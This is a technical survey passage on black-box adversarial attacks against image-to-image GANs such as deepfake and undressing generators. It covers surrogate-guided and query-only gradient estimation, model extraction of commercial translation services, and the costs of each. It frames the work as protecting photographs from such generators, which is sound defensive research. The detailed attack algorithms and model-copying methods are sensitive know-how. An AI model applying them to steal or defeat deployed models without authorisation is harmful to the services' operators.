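An attacker who can query the target can also use the surrogate's gradient as a prior, a guess about the right direction that she checks and improves with queries. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2021) classify the two uses differently in *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks. Applying the perturbation directly is a transfer attack, while the prior-guided method below is a score-based attack because the attacker repeatedly queries the target and sees numerical scores. They add that score-based attacks don't require the attacker to train a model or know the data, but a prior from a surrogate brings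 that requirement back.

The attacker cannot read the gradient $2J^{\mathsf{T}}d$ directly from a query. If she adds a small step $\sigma u$ to the picture, where $u$ is a direction of length 1, the target's output changes by about $\sigma J u$. This shows how the whole output responds to one change in the input, but the gradient depends on how every input value affects one combination of output errors. From the query she can calculate the slope of the loss in the direction $u$, which is a single number. Yeh and colleagues use the fact that the Jacobian is nearly diagonal to replace $J^{\mathsf{T}}d$ with $Jd$, which gives them a prior from the target itself.

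One option is to measure the slope for each input value in turn. With a step on either side, a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels requires 393,216 queries for one gradient. Random gradient-free estimation (RGF) takes $q$ random directions instead, and averages them:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x^* + \sigma u_i) - L(x^*)}{\sigma}\, u_i$$

Each fraction is the slope of the loss along $u_i$. A direction in which the loss rises steeply gets a large weight, and one in which it falls gets a negative weight, which reverses it. The parts of the $u_i$ unrelated to the gradient point in all directions and tend to cancel. For the nullifying loss, the attacker sends the target each slightly altered picture and computes $L$ from the picture it returns. This takes one query per direction, plus one for $L(x^*)$. Yeh and colleagues define the estimate with steps on both sides of $x^*$,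 which takes two queries per direction, although their listed algorithm uses the one-sided version.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, calculated how good the estimate is. The expected cosine between it and the true gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{N + q - 1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of input values. For the 256 by 256 picture, $N$ is 196,608, and 50 directions give a cosine of 0.016. Reaching 0.1 takes about 2,000 directions, and reaching 0.5 takes about 65,500.

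An estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only 0.016 can still be enough for an attack, because the attacker makes a new estimate at every step. The random errors differ between steps and partly cancel, while the small component along the gradient accumulates. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, plain RGF with 50 directions per step needed 1,309 queries on average, or about 26 steps, to make the Inception-v3 classifier fail. A surrogate's errors are less likely to cancel, because the same inaccurate model produces them at every step.

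RGF works only if very small input changes reach the generator, a requirement these experiments don't show. Yeh and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.001. Spread over the values of a 256 by 256 picture, a step of that length changes each one by roughly two millionths. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a website that accepts such files would round the change away before it reached the generator. An attacker could take much larger steps, but the slopes would then be less accurate. Reading the output difference $T(x^*) - x_0$ from one query is far less sensitive to rounding, since rounding the output to the nearest brightness step shifts each value by at most 0.002.

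### Biasing the queries towards the surrogate

Plain RGF chooses its directions without any idea of where the gradient might point. Cheng and colleagues bias the choice towards the surrogate's gradient, and they call the method prior-guided RGF, or P-RGF. If $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, each direction is

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\; v + \sqrt{1 - \lambda}\;\, \overline{(I - vv^{\mathsf{T}})\,\xi_i}$$

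Here $\xi_i$ is a random direction, and multiplying it by $I - vv^{\mathsf{T}}$ removes its component along $v$. The bar means the result is scaled to length 1. Each $u_i$ is a mixture of the prior and a random direction perpendicular to it, and the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. At $\lambda = 1$ every $u_i$ is the prior itself, and at $\lambda = 0$ every $u_i$ is perpendicular to it. Plain RGF corresponds to $\lambda = 1/N$.

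The best weight depends on how good the prior is. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between $v$ and the target's gradient. Cheng and colleagues looked for the $\lambda$ that brings the estimate closest to the true gradient on average, ignoring its length, which the attack normalises anyway. They found

$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{N + 2q - 2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(N+2q-2) - 1\big)}{2\alpha^2 Nq - \alpha^4 N(N+2q-2) - 1} & \text{in between} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{N+2q-2} \end{cases}$$

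For the 256 by 256 picture and 50 directions, $N + 2q - 2$ is 196,706. The lower limit on $\alpha$ is the square root of 1/196,706, or about 0.002, and the upper limit is the square root of 99/196,706, or about 0.022. Below 0.002 the prior is no better than a typical random direction, so it is best to ignore it. Above 0.022 it is best to follow the prior alone and use no queries on random directions. The table gives the optimal weight for several cosines and the cosine the resulting estimate should reach, both calculated from their formulas.

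| Cosine of surrogate's gradient with target's | Optimal weight $\lambda^*$ | Expected cosine of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| 0.030 | 1 | 0.030 |

The optimal weight is small for most of the range, but even a weight of 0.012 gives every direction a cosine of 0.11 with the prior, about 50 times that of a typical random direction. The gain over plain RGF is small until the surrogate is better than the random directions.

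The upper limit of 0.022 for trusting a surrogate completely is low because 50 queries are very few for estimating a gradient with almost 200,000 components. Cosines measured between classifiers fall on both sides of this limit. Liu and colleagues found averages of 0.01 to 0.04 between ImageNet networks. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average between surrogates and black-box models of 0.024 with a standard attack and 0.032 with its proposed attack. A surrogate of that quality is thus at least about as useful as 50 queries per step. Measuring the same cosines for generators would show whether this holds for them too.

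The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$, but with queries she can estimate it, because it is a single number and not a whole gradient. One query at $x^* + \sigma v$ gives the slope of the loss along the prior. Dividing it by the length of the target's gradient gives $\alpha$. To find that length, Cheng and colleagues measure the slope along $M$ random directions $w_m$ and use the fact that the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one averages $1/N$:

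$$\|\nabla L\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\frac{L(x^* + \sigma w_m) - L(x^*)}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

They set $M$ to 10, which in theory gives an error of about a fifth, and repeat this part only every ten steps because the length changes slowly. The check also shows when the prior points the wrong way. If the slope along $v$ is negative, the attacker reverses $v$ and uses it, an option she doesn't have when she applies a perturbation blindly.

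The advice to follow the prior alone applies to this way of combining the two sources of information. Cheng and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which averages a plain RGF estimate with the surrogate's gradient, weighting each roughly in proportion to its expected cosine. With averaging, the queries always improve the expected cosine. At an $\alpha$ of 0.03, their formulas give a cosine of about 0.034 using 50 queries, compared with 0.030 for the prior alone. In practice they skip the queries when the prior is good enough, and the two methods performed almost equally well against ordinary classifiers. Averaging did better against classifiers with certain defences, such as one that compresses each picture before classifying it (69.4% success against 61.4%).

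The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, three target classifiers and a surrogate of related design, ResNet-152. The attack could make at most 10,000 queries per photograph, and the limit on the perturbation's total length was equivalent to an average change of about 8 brightness steps per pixel.

| Target | RGF: success | RGF: average queries | P-RGF: success | P-RGF: average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
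| Inception-v3 | 97.7% | 1,309 | 98.1% | 745 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8% | 749 | 99.6% | 331 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 673 | 99.6% | 265 |

The prior reduced the number of queries by 43% to 61%, while the success rate stayed close to 100%. With a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel, similar to the limit Ruiz and colleagues used against deepfake generators, it cut queries by 37% to 49%. Choosing the optimal weight at each step was essential. The attack on Inception-v3 took 1,119 queries with the weight fixed at 0.5 and 1,021 with it fixed at 0.05. The surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start of an attack and less useful as the picture moved away from the original, so no fixed weight suits the whole attack.

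An attacker can also save queries with simpler guidance than a surrogate. Gradients of image classifiers tend to be similar for neighbouring pixels, so Cheng and colleagues tried random directions made from coarse patterns, 50 by 50 blocks in three colours, enlarged to full size. This reduced the number of values to search from well over 100,000 to 7,500. Without a surrogate, the coarse patterns cut the average number of queries for Inception-v3 from 1,309 to 910, and adding the surrogate cut it to 649. By their formulas, if half of the gradient's length lay within such patterns, the surrogate's gradient would need a cosine of about 0.057 with the hidden one, rather than 0.022, before following the surrogate alone became the best choice.

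All of these targets were classifiers. When Yeh and colleagues tried P-RGF on three image generators, it succeeded no more often than plain RGF.

### An attack with six queries

P-RGF tests the surrogate's gradient with dozens of queries around each step. Lord and colleagues argue that this is too cautious. They think researchers had overestimated how often a surrogate's gradient fails, and that an attacker does better to take a large step along it and check afterwards.

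1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the surrogate at the current picture and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the picture a fixed distance along it, clip it back into the budget, and query the target. If the loss has improved, keep the new picture and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, try the same distance in the opposite direction.
4. If that fails too, repeat steps 1 to 3 with another surrogate, if there is one.
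5. If every surrogate fails, take a random mixture of the gradients of one surrogate's class scores and try that in both directions. Draw new mixtures until one improves the loss, then return to step 1.

They tested it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs per target, with the same limit on total length and the same surrogate as Cheng and colleagues. The table compares it with three other attacks: P-RGF as published, P-RGF with better settings that include ten directions per step, and a version of their own attack that stops when the surrogate's gradient fails. The query figures are medians, so they are not comparable with Cheng and colleagues' averages, which a few difficult photographs pull up.

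| Target | Lord and colleagues: median queries | Lord and colleagues: success | P-RGF as published: median queries | P-RGF with better settings: median queries | Surrogate's gradient alone: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 128 | 48 | 58.55% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 62 | 16 | 75.90% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 282 | 90 | 38.25% |

A median of 6 queries against VGG-16 means that the surrogate's direction is typically right almost every time. The budget limited the perturbation's total length to about 12.3, and each step had a length of 2, so only about six steps fit in a straight line. The typical attack therefore moves from the photograph towards the edge of the budget along the surrogate's gradient and queries the target once per step to confirm that the loss is moving the right way.

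P-RGF's improvement with only ten directions per step agrees with the formula for $\lambda^*$. On the 256 by 256 picture, ten directions lower the upper limit from 0.022 to about 0.010, so a surrogate of ordinary quality would be worth following alone. In that sense, Cheng and colleagues' theory already supports relying on the surrogate, but their default of 50 queries per step obscured this.

The results in the last column of the table limit the claim of Lord and colleagues. With no fallback, the surrogate's gradient failed on 41% of the photographs for VGG-16 and on 62% for Inception-v3. Using four surrogates of different designs raised the success rates to 98.65% and 80.20%. An attacker with four surrogates and query access to the target therefore rarely needs anything else against VGG-16. But that result depends partly on the queries, which let the attacker detect a bad step and reverse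 it or switch to another surrogate. An attacker who applies a finished perturbation without querying the target cannot do this.

Lord and colleagues also tested whether a fixed set of directions could replace computing a new surrogate gradient for each picture. They collected gradients from many photographs, extracted the directions that recurred most, and tried these in order. This worked much better than altering single pixels but no better than generic wave patterns, and both sets of directions needed far more queries than the surrogate's gradient at the current picture. The gradient's advantage thus comes from information about the particular photograph, which supports recomputing it at every step of an attack.

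Lord and colleagues attribute the low query counts to the networks having learned similar functions, although nobody had trained the surrogates to imitate the targets. All the networks had learned the same task from the same collection of photographs, so the result is an optimistic guide for someone attacking a hidden generator. The attacker also saw the target's full scores. Lord and colleagues call the realism of that assumption controversial and take no position on it, but a similar assumption is more natural for a generator, since its output is the product the user asked for.

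The attack's objective is one feature that carries over less well to generators. When Lord and colleagues required a particular wrong label, the surrogates' gradients alone were enough for only a large minority of 1,000 photographs, even with four surrogates. The others needed the random mixtures at least once. A nullifying attack also aims for a specific result.

When the surrogate's loss gradient fails against a classifier, the attacker can fall back on random mixtures of the surrogate's class-score gradients. A classifier with 1,000 labels has a Jacobian with 1,000 rows, so a small change to the picture affects its scores through at most 1,000 independent directions. For Inception-v3, the mixtures therefore search only 1,000 of 268,203 dimensions. An image-to-image GAN has as many output values as input values, so its Jacobian can respond to every direction in the input, and random mixtures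 of its rows need not narrow the search at all. If the loss gradient fails against a generator, the attacker may have nothing better than the random directions of RGF, which reach a cosine of 0.016 with the true gradient after 50 queries.

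## What it takes to train a surrogate of an image generator

Yeh and colleagues give the data and computation needed for training as one reason to avoid surrogates. They write that training a CycleGAN means collecting thousands of relevant pictures and running hundreds of epochs (passes through the training set) on a pair of models with about $10^7$ parameters. That is the right order of magnitude, as Zhu and colleagues used 2,116 pictures and 200 epochs for their horses and zebras.

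However, the estimate assumes that the attacker trains a generator from scratch, as the target's developer did. If she can query the target, she can instead train a copy on the outputs it returns (model extraction). The table lists what each route requires.

| | Independent training | Model extraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the target | What kind of edit it makes | What kind of edit it makes |
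| Pictures of the input kind | Yes | Yes |
| Pictures of the output kind | Yes | No, the target supplies them |
| Queries | None | One per input picture |
| Networks to train | Four for a CycleGAN | Two for a pix2pix model |

### Training independently on similar data

To train a surrogate of a hair-colouring generator, the attacker needs one set of photographs of black-haired people and one of blond people, both easy to find in public portrait collections. A surrogate of DeepNude would require thousands of nude photographs, which raise ethical problems and are also harder to obtain than computing time. The pictures also need cleaning and cropping to resemble the target's inputs. Yeh and colleagues had to do some of this work for a generator that turns blue shirts red, assembling a set of clean images from Google Image Search.

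In *Initiative Defense against Facial Manipulation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a surrogate independently, without using the target's outputs. They used 100,000 portraits from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, to train the surrogate and another 100,000 to train the target.

They also replaced projected gradient descent with a perturbation generator, a second network that outputs a perturbation for a portrait in a single pass. At each training step, they first updated the surrogate on unaltered portraits, then updated the perturbation generator to increase the difference between the surrogate's outputs for the unaltered and altered portraits. When they instead trained the perturbation generator against a finished surrogate, it satisfied its objective almost at once and got stuck in a poor solution.

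The table shows how often the attack distorted the target's output by more than 0.05, the threshold Ruiz and colleagues used. The perturbation intensity was also 0.05. For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran the method of Ruiz and colleagues, which optimises a perturbation for each photograph separately. They evidently also ran this optimisation on a model other than the target. In the columns marked "new edit", the target made an edit that the surrogate had not been trained on.

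| Target's design | Per-photograph attack, same edit | Perturbation generator, same edit | Per-photograph attack, new edit | Perturbation generator, new edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual network, as in the surrogate | 35% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| Deeper residual network | 4% | 90% | 5% | 93% |
| Plain convolutional network | 54% | 93% | 0% | 95% |
| U-Net | 3% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

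The perturbation generator succeeded at least 90% of the time against targets that the attacker had never queried, while the per-photograph attack mostly failed. How the attacker uses a surrogate therefore seems to matter as much as the surrogate itself. One possible explanation, which Demontis and colleagues gave for complicated classifiers, is that gradient steps follow quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. A perturbation generator has to work on 100,000 portraits, against a surrogate that changes at every step, so it gains little from exploiting those quirks. Success fell to between 45% and 96% without alternating training, which fits this explanation.

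The test favored the attacker in two ways. The surrogate and target were trained on two halves of the same collection, a closer match than an outsider could expect. Huang and colleagues also aimed only to distort the output, not to make the target return the original portrait.

### Extracting a copy from the target's outputs

Extraction applies the query-and-train approach that Papernot and colleagues used on classifiers to generators. Each query gives the attacker a matched pair of pictures, so she can use a paired method such as pix2pix even if the target's developer could not:

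$$\min_S \max_D \; L_{\text{adv}}(S, D) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\|S(x) - T(x)\|_1$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial objective, and the second term penalises the copy for each pixel in which its output differs from the target's.

Szyller, Duddu and colleagues published the first extraction attack on image translators in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (2021). They trained three target models themselves, then copied each one using images from a different dataset.

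| Task | Target and its training data | Copy and number of queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs to Monet paintings | CycleGAN, 6,287 photographs plus paintings | Pix2pix, 14,034 |
| Selfies to anime faces | U-GAT-IT (a relative of CycleGAN), 3,400 selfies and 3,400 anime faces | Pix2pix, 162,770 |
| Enlarging pictures fourfold | SRGAN, 800 pairs | SRResNet, 2,650 |

They scored the first two tasks by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures using features extracted by a standard classifier. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. On photographs that neither model had seen in training, the target's Monet pictures had an FID of 49.59 against real Monets, and the copy's had 53.99. For anime faces, the figures were 56.06 and 69.42. The copies' outputs were much closer to the targets' outputs than to the real pictures, with FIDs of 15.38 for Monet pictures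 and 19.67 for anime faces.

Szyller and colleagues also asked 125 people to rate the pictures from 1 to 5. The Monet target averaged 3.20 and its copy 2.91. The difference was statistically significant but within the margin the researchers had set for calling the models equivalent. The anime models scored almost the same, at 3.11 and 3.08.

The enlarging task can be scored pixel by pixel with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a higher value means a closer match. On the benchmark pictures, the copy's outputs had a PSNR of 20.64 decibels against the target's, a typical difference of about 24 of the 255 brightness steps. That gap is large for anyone who needs the copy to match the target at each pixel, although Szyller and colleagues call the copy's performance similar to the target's.

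Fewer queries would have been enough for two of the tasks. The Monet copy stopped improving at about three quarters of the data, and the anime copy at about half, or some 80,000 queries. The enlarging copy was still improving when the pictures ran out. When data were short, flipping pictures left to right during training improved the style copies' scores by about 5% without extra queries.

The target's operator may struggle to stop such an attack. The queries are ordinary photographs of the kind the service expects, so defences that look for unusual queries do not apply. Szyller and colleagues also tried marking 0.5% of the outputs with blur, text or a change to monochrome, hoping the copy would reproduce the marks. Traces of the marks appeared in the first 5 to 10 epochs of training and then vanished.

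### Fewer queries

Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation* that much of the difficulty arises because the attacker's images differ from those the target was built for. Their target had learned to turn horses photographed in the wild into zebras, but their own horse images included sculptures and paintings. The target failed to turn some of these into zebras, and the failures became wrong examples in the surrogate's training data.

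Their remedy has two parts. One is an extra penalty on differences in fine detail between the copy's output and the target's. The other is sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. If $w$ are the copy's weights, $L$ its training loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, each update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|}\right)$$

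Each training step temporarily moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the training time.

| Task | Method | Queries | FID from real pictures of the output kind | FID from the target's outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horses to zebras (target's own FID: 63.08) | Szyller and colleagues | 2,623 | 115.09 | 75.65 |
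| | Szyller and colleagues | 5,372 | 86.88 | 59.96 |
| | Mi and colleagues | 2,623 | 82.63 | 57.87 |
| Photographs to Van Gogh (target's own FID: 109.78) | Szyller and colleagues | 2,000 | 112.31 | 59.83 |
| | Szyller and colleagues | 4,000 | 120.55 | 64.27 |
| | Mi and colleagues | 2,000 | 110.00 | 59.09 |

On the zebra task, the new method did better with 2,623 queries than the old one did with twice as many. The Van Gogh results are less persuasive because the two methods were nearly tied at 2,000 queries and the old one got worse with more data.

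Mi and colleagues then copied three cartoon filters from the commercial services Imglarger and Baidu AI Cloud, using 2,000 pictures for each filter. The FIDs between the copies' outputs and the services' outputs were 51.67 to 64.65, slightly better than the older method's 60.89 to 68.55. The researchers could not check how well the copies turned pictures into cartoons, because the services' training data are secret.

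Spingarn and Michaeli (2024) went much further in *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example*, training copies in a few minutes on one input and its output. This works because many translators process a picture locally. If each output pixel depends only on the surrounding 50 by 50 input pixels, a single 512 by 512 picture provides 214,369 overlapping patches as training examples. Copying also takes less data than learning the task from scratch because the target's outputs contain no noise. Similarly, four exact points are enough to determine a cubic curve, while noisy points only allow an estimate.

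Researchers copied several commercial models for medical images using examples from company websites and published papers, but the method did noticeably worse when the target had to treat different pictures differently, for example by removing different kinds of blur. An undressing tool is likely to be hard to copy this way for the same reason, since what it paints in one place depends on the pose and the rest of the body. Changing hair colour is a more local edit.

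An attacker can also shorten training by starting from an existing model. *RAPID* (2026) describes this for text-to-image services, where attackers collect prompts and outputs in the same way and often fine-tune an openly available generator.

### Similar outputs do not guarantee similar gradients

These scores measure whether a copy makes pictures similar to the target's, but attack transfer depends on the copy's gradients. Neither Szyller and colleagues nor Mi and colleagues compared their copies' gradients with the targets'.

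A one-pixel example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose the target returns the pixel's value $x$ unchanged, and the copy returns

$$S(x) = x + 0.004\,\sin(x/0.002)$$

The outputs of the target and the copy never differ by more than 0.004, about one brightness step, which is too small to see. The target's slope is 1 everywhere, but the copy's slope is $1 + 2\cos(x/0.002)$, which swings between -1 and 3. At some brightness levels, an attacker following the copy's slope would therefore move the pixel the wrong way. Real copies may not have such ripples, but the training objective does little to prevent them because it compares only outputs, and only for the pictures in the training set.

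FID is even worse than a pixel-by-pixel comparison at showing how closely a copy matches its target, because it compares whole collections of images. A copy can score well and still give a particular person a different face than the target would. Szyller and colleagues saw this with the anime models, where the target and the copy sometimes turned the same selfie into equally convincing characters with different features.

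The closest they came to testing transfer was an experiment on defences, in which perturbations computed on the CycleGAN target did not work on the pix2pix copy. An attacker needs transfer from the copy to the target, but the cosine similarity between two gradients is the same in either order, so this failure suggests that her perturbations may not transfer either. The evidence is weak because they illustrate the result with a single picture and give no success rate.

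Spingarn and Michaeli trained two versions of a model that translates between microscope stains, one to minimise squared error and the other by the pix2pix method, and copied each from a single picture. The copy of the squared-error model matched its original to 34.56 decibels, a typical difference of about 5 brightness steps. The copy of the pix2pix model reached only 28.56, or about 10 steps. They believe adversarial training makes models respond more abruptly to small changes in the input, so they are harder to imitate. If so, the gradients of image-to-image GANs are likely to be harder to reproduce than those of other translators.

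Yeh and colleagues trained a surrogate for their blond-hair generator with the same design and procedure as the target, and tracked the cosine similarity between its gradient and the true one during a white-box attack. Their own prior, which they get by querying the target, had a cosine similarity at least 216% higher. But they trained the surrogate on only 100 images, and they consider thousands necessary. The paper describes these images in one place as a sample like the original training set and in another as the test images themselves, and using the test images would have favoured the surrogate. The measurement shows that a badly undertrained surrogate has a poor gradient, but not how good the gradient would be if the surrogate were trained on thousands of images.

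An attacker could try to make an extracted copy match the target's gradients by also querying the target with slightly altered versions of each photograph. The training pairs would then show how the target responds to small changes, much as the synthetic digits of Papernot and colleagues did for classifiers. One altered version per photograph would double the number of queries.

### The cost of a surrogate and the cost of queries

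An attacker trains a surrogate once and can then use it on any number of photographs. An attack that estimates gradients from queries starts over with each photograph. On the blond-hair generator, the surrogate-free attack of Yeh and colleagues averaged 42,917 queries per photograph. Each query runs the target once, so the computation for both approaches can be measured in forward passes, or single runs of a generator.

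A CycleGAN training step runs the generators four times, since it translates a picture from each set there and back. Backpropagation costs about twice as much as the forward pass, which brings the total to 12 passes. The discriminators and the additional loss terms in some versions raise it to perhaps 20. With 1,000 pictures and 200 epochs, training takes

$$1{,}000 \times 200 \times 20 = 4{,}000{,}000 \text{ passes}$$

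which is what the query attack would spend on about 93 photographs. A pix2pix step is cheaper, at perhaps 5 passes, or 10 with sharpness-aware minimisation. The next table replaces the assumed number of pictures with published ones. The 200 epochs are also published for the horses and zebras, but neither extraction paper gives its number of epochs, so the figures of 200 and 20 for the copies are assumptions.

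| Surrogate | Pictures | Epochs | Passes per step | Total passes | Equivalent in photographs at 42,917 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CycleGAN, round numbers | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 4.0 million | 93 |
| CycleGAN, horses and zebras (larger set) | 1,177 | 200 | 20 | 4.7 million | 110 |
| Copy by Mi and colleagues, zebras | 2,623 | 200 | 10 | 5.2 million | 122 |
| Copy by Szyller and colleagues, anime, half the data | 81,385 | 20 | 5 | 8.1 million | 190 |
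| Test surrogate of Yeh and colleagues | 100 | 200 | 20 | 0.4 million | 9 |

By these estimates, a full-sized surrogate saves more passes than its training used after about 90 to 190 photographs, though the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Counting passes alone, training one would soon be worthwhile for a service that protects thousands of users' pictures, but not for someone protecting ten photographs.

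But a query can take longer than a training pass, and it may also cost money. Training runs on the attacker's own hardware, where a graphics card that manages 100 passes a second would finish 4 million in about 11 hours. Queries run on someone else's server, and at one per second, the 42,917 queries for a single photograph take about 12 hours. Mi and colleagues list prices from $0.0064 to $0.09 per picture for commercial translation services. At those prices, the query attack costs between $275 and $3,863 per photograph, while the 2,000 queries for an extracted copy cost between $13 and $180 in total. Szyller and colleagues, who assumed $0.016 per query, estimated that copying their anime model would cost about $1,250. At the same price per query, that would pay for the query attack on fewer than two photographs.

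On these figures the surrogate looks like a bargain, even for someone with a handful of photographs. All of this assumes that perturbations computed on it transfer. Let $C$ be the number of passes needed to train the surrogate, $c$ the number of queries per photograph without one, and $p$ the share of photographs on which the surrogate's perturbation works. The attacker can check each result with one query and fall back on the query attack when it fails. Ignoring the few passes needed to compute each perturbation, the surrogate saves $pc$ queries per photograph on average, so it pays for itself after

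$$n = \frac{C}{p\,c}$$

photographs. With $C$ at 4 million and $c$ at 42,917, that is 93 photographs if every perturbation transfers and 186 if half do. At the 4% that the per-photograph attack achieved against a deeper residual network in the tests by Huang and colleagues, it is about 2,300. If none transfer, the surrogate never pays for itself, however cheap it was to train. None of these researchers measured $p$ for a nullifying attack computed on an extracted copy, which is the number a defender would most need to know.

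## Attacking without a surrogate, and how the two compare

An attacker without a surrogate can learn about the target only from its outputs. Attacking a classifier this way takes several hundred queries per photograph. Two research groups adapted such attacks to image-to-image GANs in 2020 and 2021, and the second also compared its attack with one guided by a surrogate.

### Attacks that only query the target

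In *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations*, Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) adapted three attacks on classifiers by replacing the classification loss with a distance between images.

- NES (natural evolution strategies) is a close relative of RGF. It tries random directions in opposite pairs and averages them, weighted by the loss that each one produces.
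- Bandits-TD spends only two queries per step. To make up for this, it carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.
- SimBA estimates no gradient. It picks a direction, such as a single value in the picture, moves a fixed distance along it and queries the target. If the loss improves, it keeps the change. If not, it tries the opposite direction and then goes on to another one.

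All three attacks start from scratch on each new photograph. The researchers suspected that successful perturbations for different photographs have something in common, so they built a fourth attack, LUP (leaking universal perturbations), to exploit it.

1. Attack a small set of photographs with SimBA, up to 1,000 rounds each.
2. Run a principal component analysis on the resulting perturbations. This extracts the directions that account for most of the variation among them.
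3. For a new photograph, try these directions in order, and keep or reject each one by SimBA's rule.
4. After 20 rounds without improvement, return to SimBA's ordinary directions.

The tests used two generators that edit portraits. The researchers ran a nullifying attack against GANimation, which changes facial expressions, using 1,000 portraits with three expressions each. They ran a distorting attack against StarGAN using 200 portraits with five edits each, such as blond hair or old age. Every attack could make at most 10,000 queries.

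| Attack | GANimation: average queries | GANimation: success | StarGAN: average queries | StarGAN: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 598 | 98.8% | 1,001 | 99.8% |
| Bandits-TD | 855 | 96.3% | 4,901 | 52.2% |
| SimBA | 551 | 97.9% | 444 | 100% |
| LUP | 393 | 98.6% | 313 | 100% |

Reusing old directions took about 30% fewer queries than SimBA on average. The query counts were skewed, with about half of the GANimation attacks needing fewer than 20. For those portraits, a few directions learned from other people's faces were enough.

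Learning the directions also takes queries, which the table leaves out. Ruiz and colleagues used 83,952 queries for GANimation and 16,147 for StarGAN. LUP saves 158 queries per attack on GANimation and 131 on StarGAN, so it makes up for the learning queries after about 530 and 120 attacks, respectively. Like a surrogate, it suits a service that protects many photographs, though it provides only a list of directions and no gradient for the particular picture.

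Bandits-TD, a strong attack on classifiers, did badly on StarGAN. The researchers saw its loss swing up and down and concluded that the gradient at one step is a poor predictor of the gradient at the next. If so, a surrogate has to match the target along the whole path of an attack, not only at the original photograph.

Some of these perturbations look quite different from those of projected gradient descent. SimBA's step was 0.4, and the listed algorithm has no clipping. If each step changes a single value, the average L2 norm of 4.87 on GANimation corresponds to about 150 altered values, each changed by far more than any budget in this literature. A practical advantage of changes this large is that they survive rounding in an ordinary image file, unlike RGF's tiny steps. The researchers judged LUP's altered portraits on StarGAN imperceptibly different from the originals.

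### Staying within the pixel limits

In 2021, Yeh and colleagues published the limit-aware self-guiding gradient sliding attack (LaS-GSA). It keeps RGF and projected gradient descent and adds three techniques, two of which deal with clipping.

They object to clipping because it turns the step away from the estimated gradient and shortens it. Clipping certainly shortens the step, but turning it isn't always harmful, and their proof that it is fails in a simple case. Suppose moving along $(1, -0.2)$ is the best way to improve the loss, and the queries give an estimate of $(1, 0.5)$. If the second pixel is already at its upper limit, clipping cancels its move, which was in the wrong direction. With only 50 random directions, the estimate gets the sign of a given pixel wrong almost half the time, so clipping must remove nearly as many wrong moves as right ones.

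Limit-aware sampling, the first technique, changes how the attack draws its random directions. Plain RGF gives every pixel value the same chance of a large move. Here, the attack multiplies each random direction $r$, value by value, by a scale $b$:

$$\xi_i = b_i\, r_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{\Omega_i^+ + \Omega_i^-}{2}$$

where $\Omega_i^+$ and $\Omega_i^-$ are the distances by which value $i$ may still rise and fall. (The published formula has a comma in place of the plus sign, and a sum is the most likely reading.) With a budget of 0.1, a value that starts at 0.5 may range from 0.4 to 0.6, so its scale is 0.1. One that starts at 0.98 may range from 0.88 to 1, so its scale is 0.06, and the queries spend less effort on it.

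On this reading, the scale never changes during an attack, because when a value rises, the room above it shrinks by exactly as much as the room below it grows. A mid-grey pixel stuck at its upper limit therefore gets the same weight as one that can still move both ways. The technique only affects pixels within 0.1 of black or white, but a portrait of someone with black hair has many of these.

The second technique, gradient sliding, restores the length that clipping takes away. Let $l$ be the length of the intended step. The attack starts at the current picture $s_1$, takes the clipped step to $s_2$, and then continues in the direction it has just moved:

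$$s_i = \text{clip}\!\left(s_{i-1} + l_i\, \frac{s_{i-1} - s_{i-2}}{\|s_{i-1} - s_{i-2}\|}\right)$$

where $l_i$ is whatever remains of $l$ after the distance already covered. This follows their verbal description. The published formula does not scale the difference to length 1, and the pseudocode subtracts in the opposite order, which would send the slide backwards.

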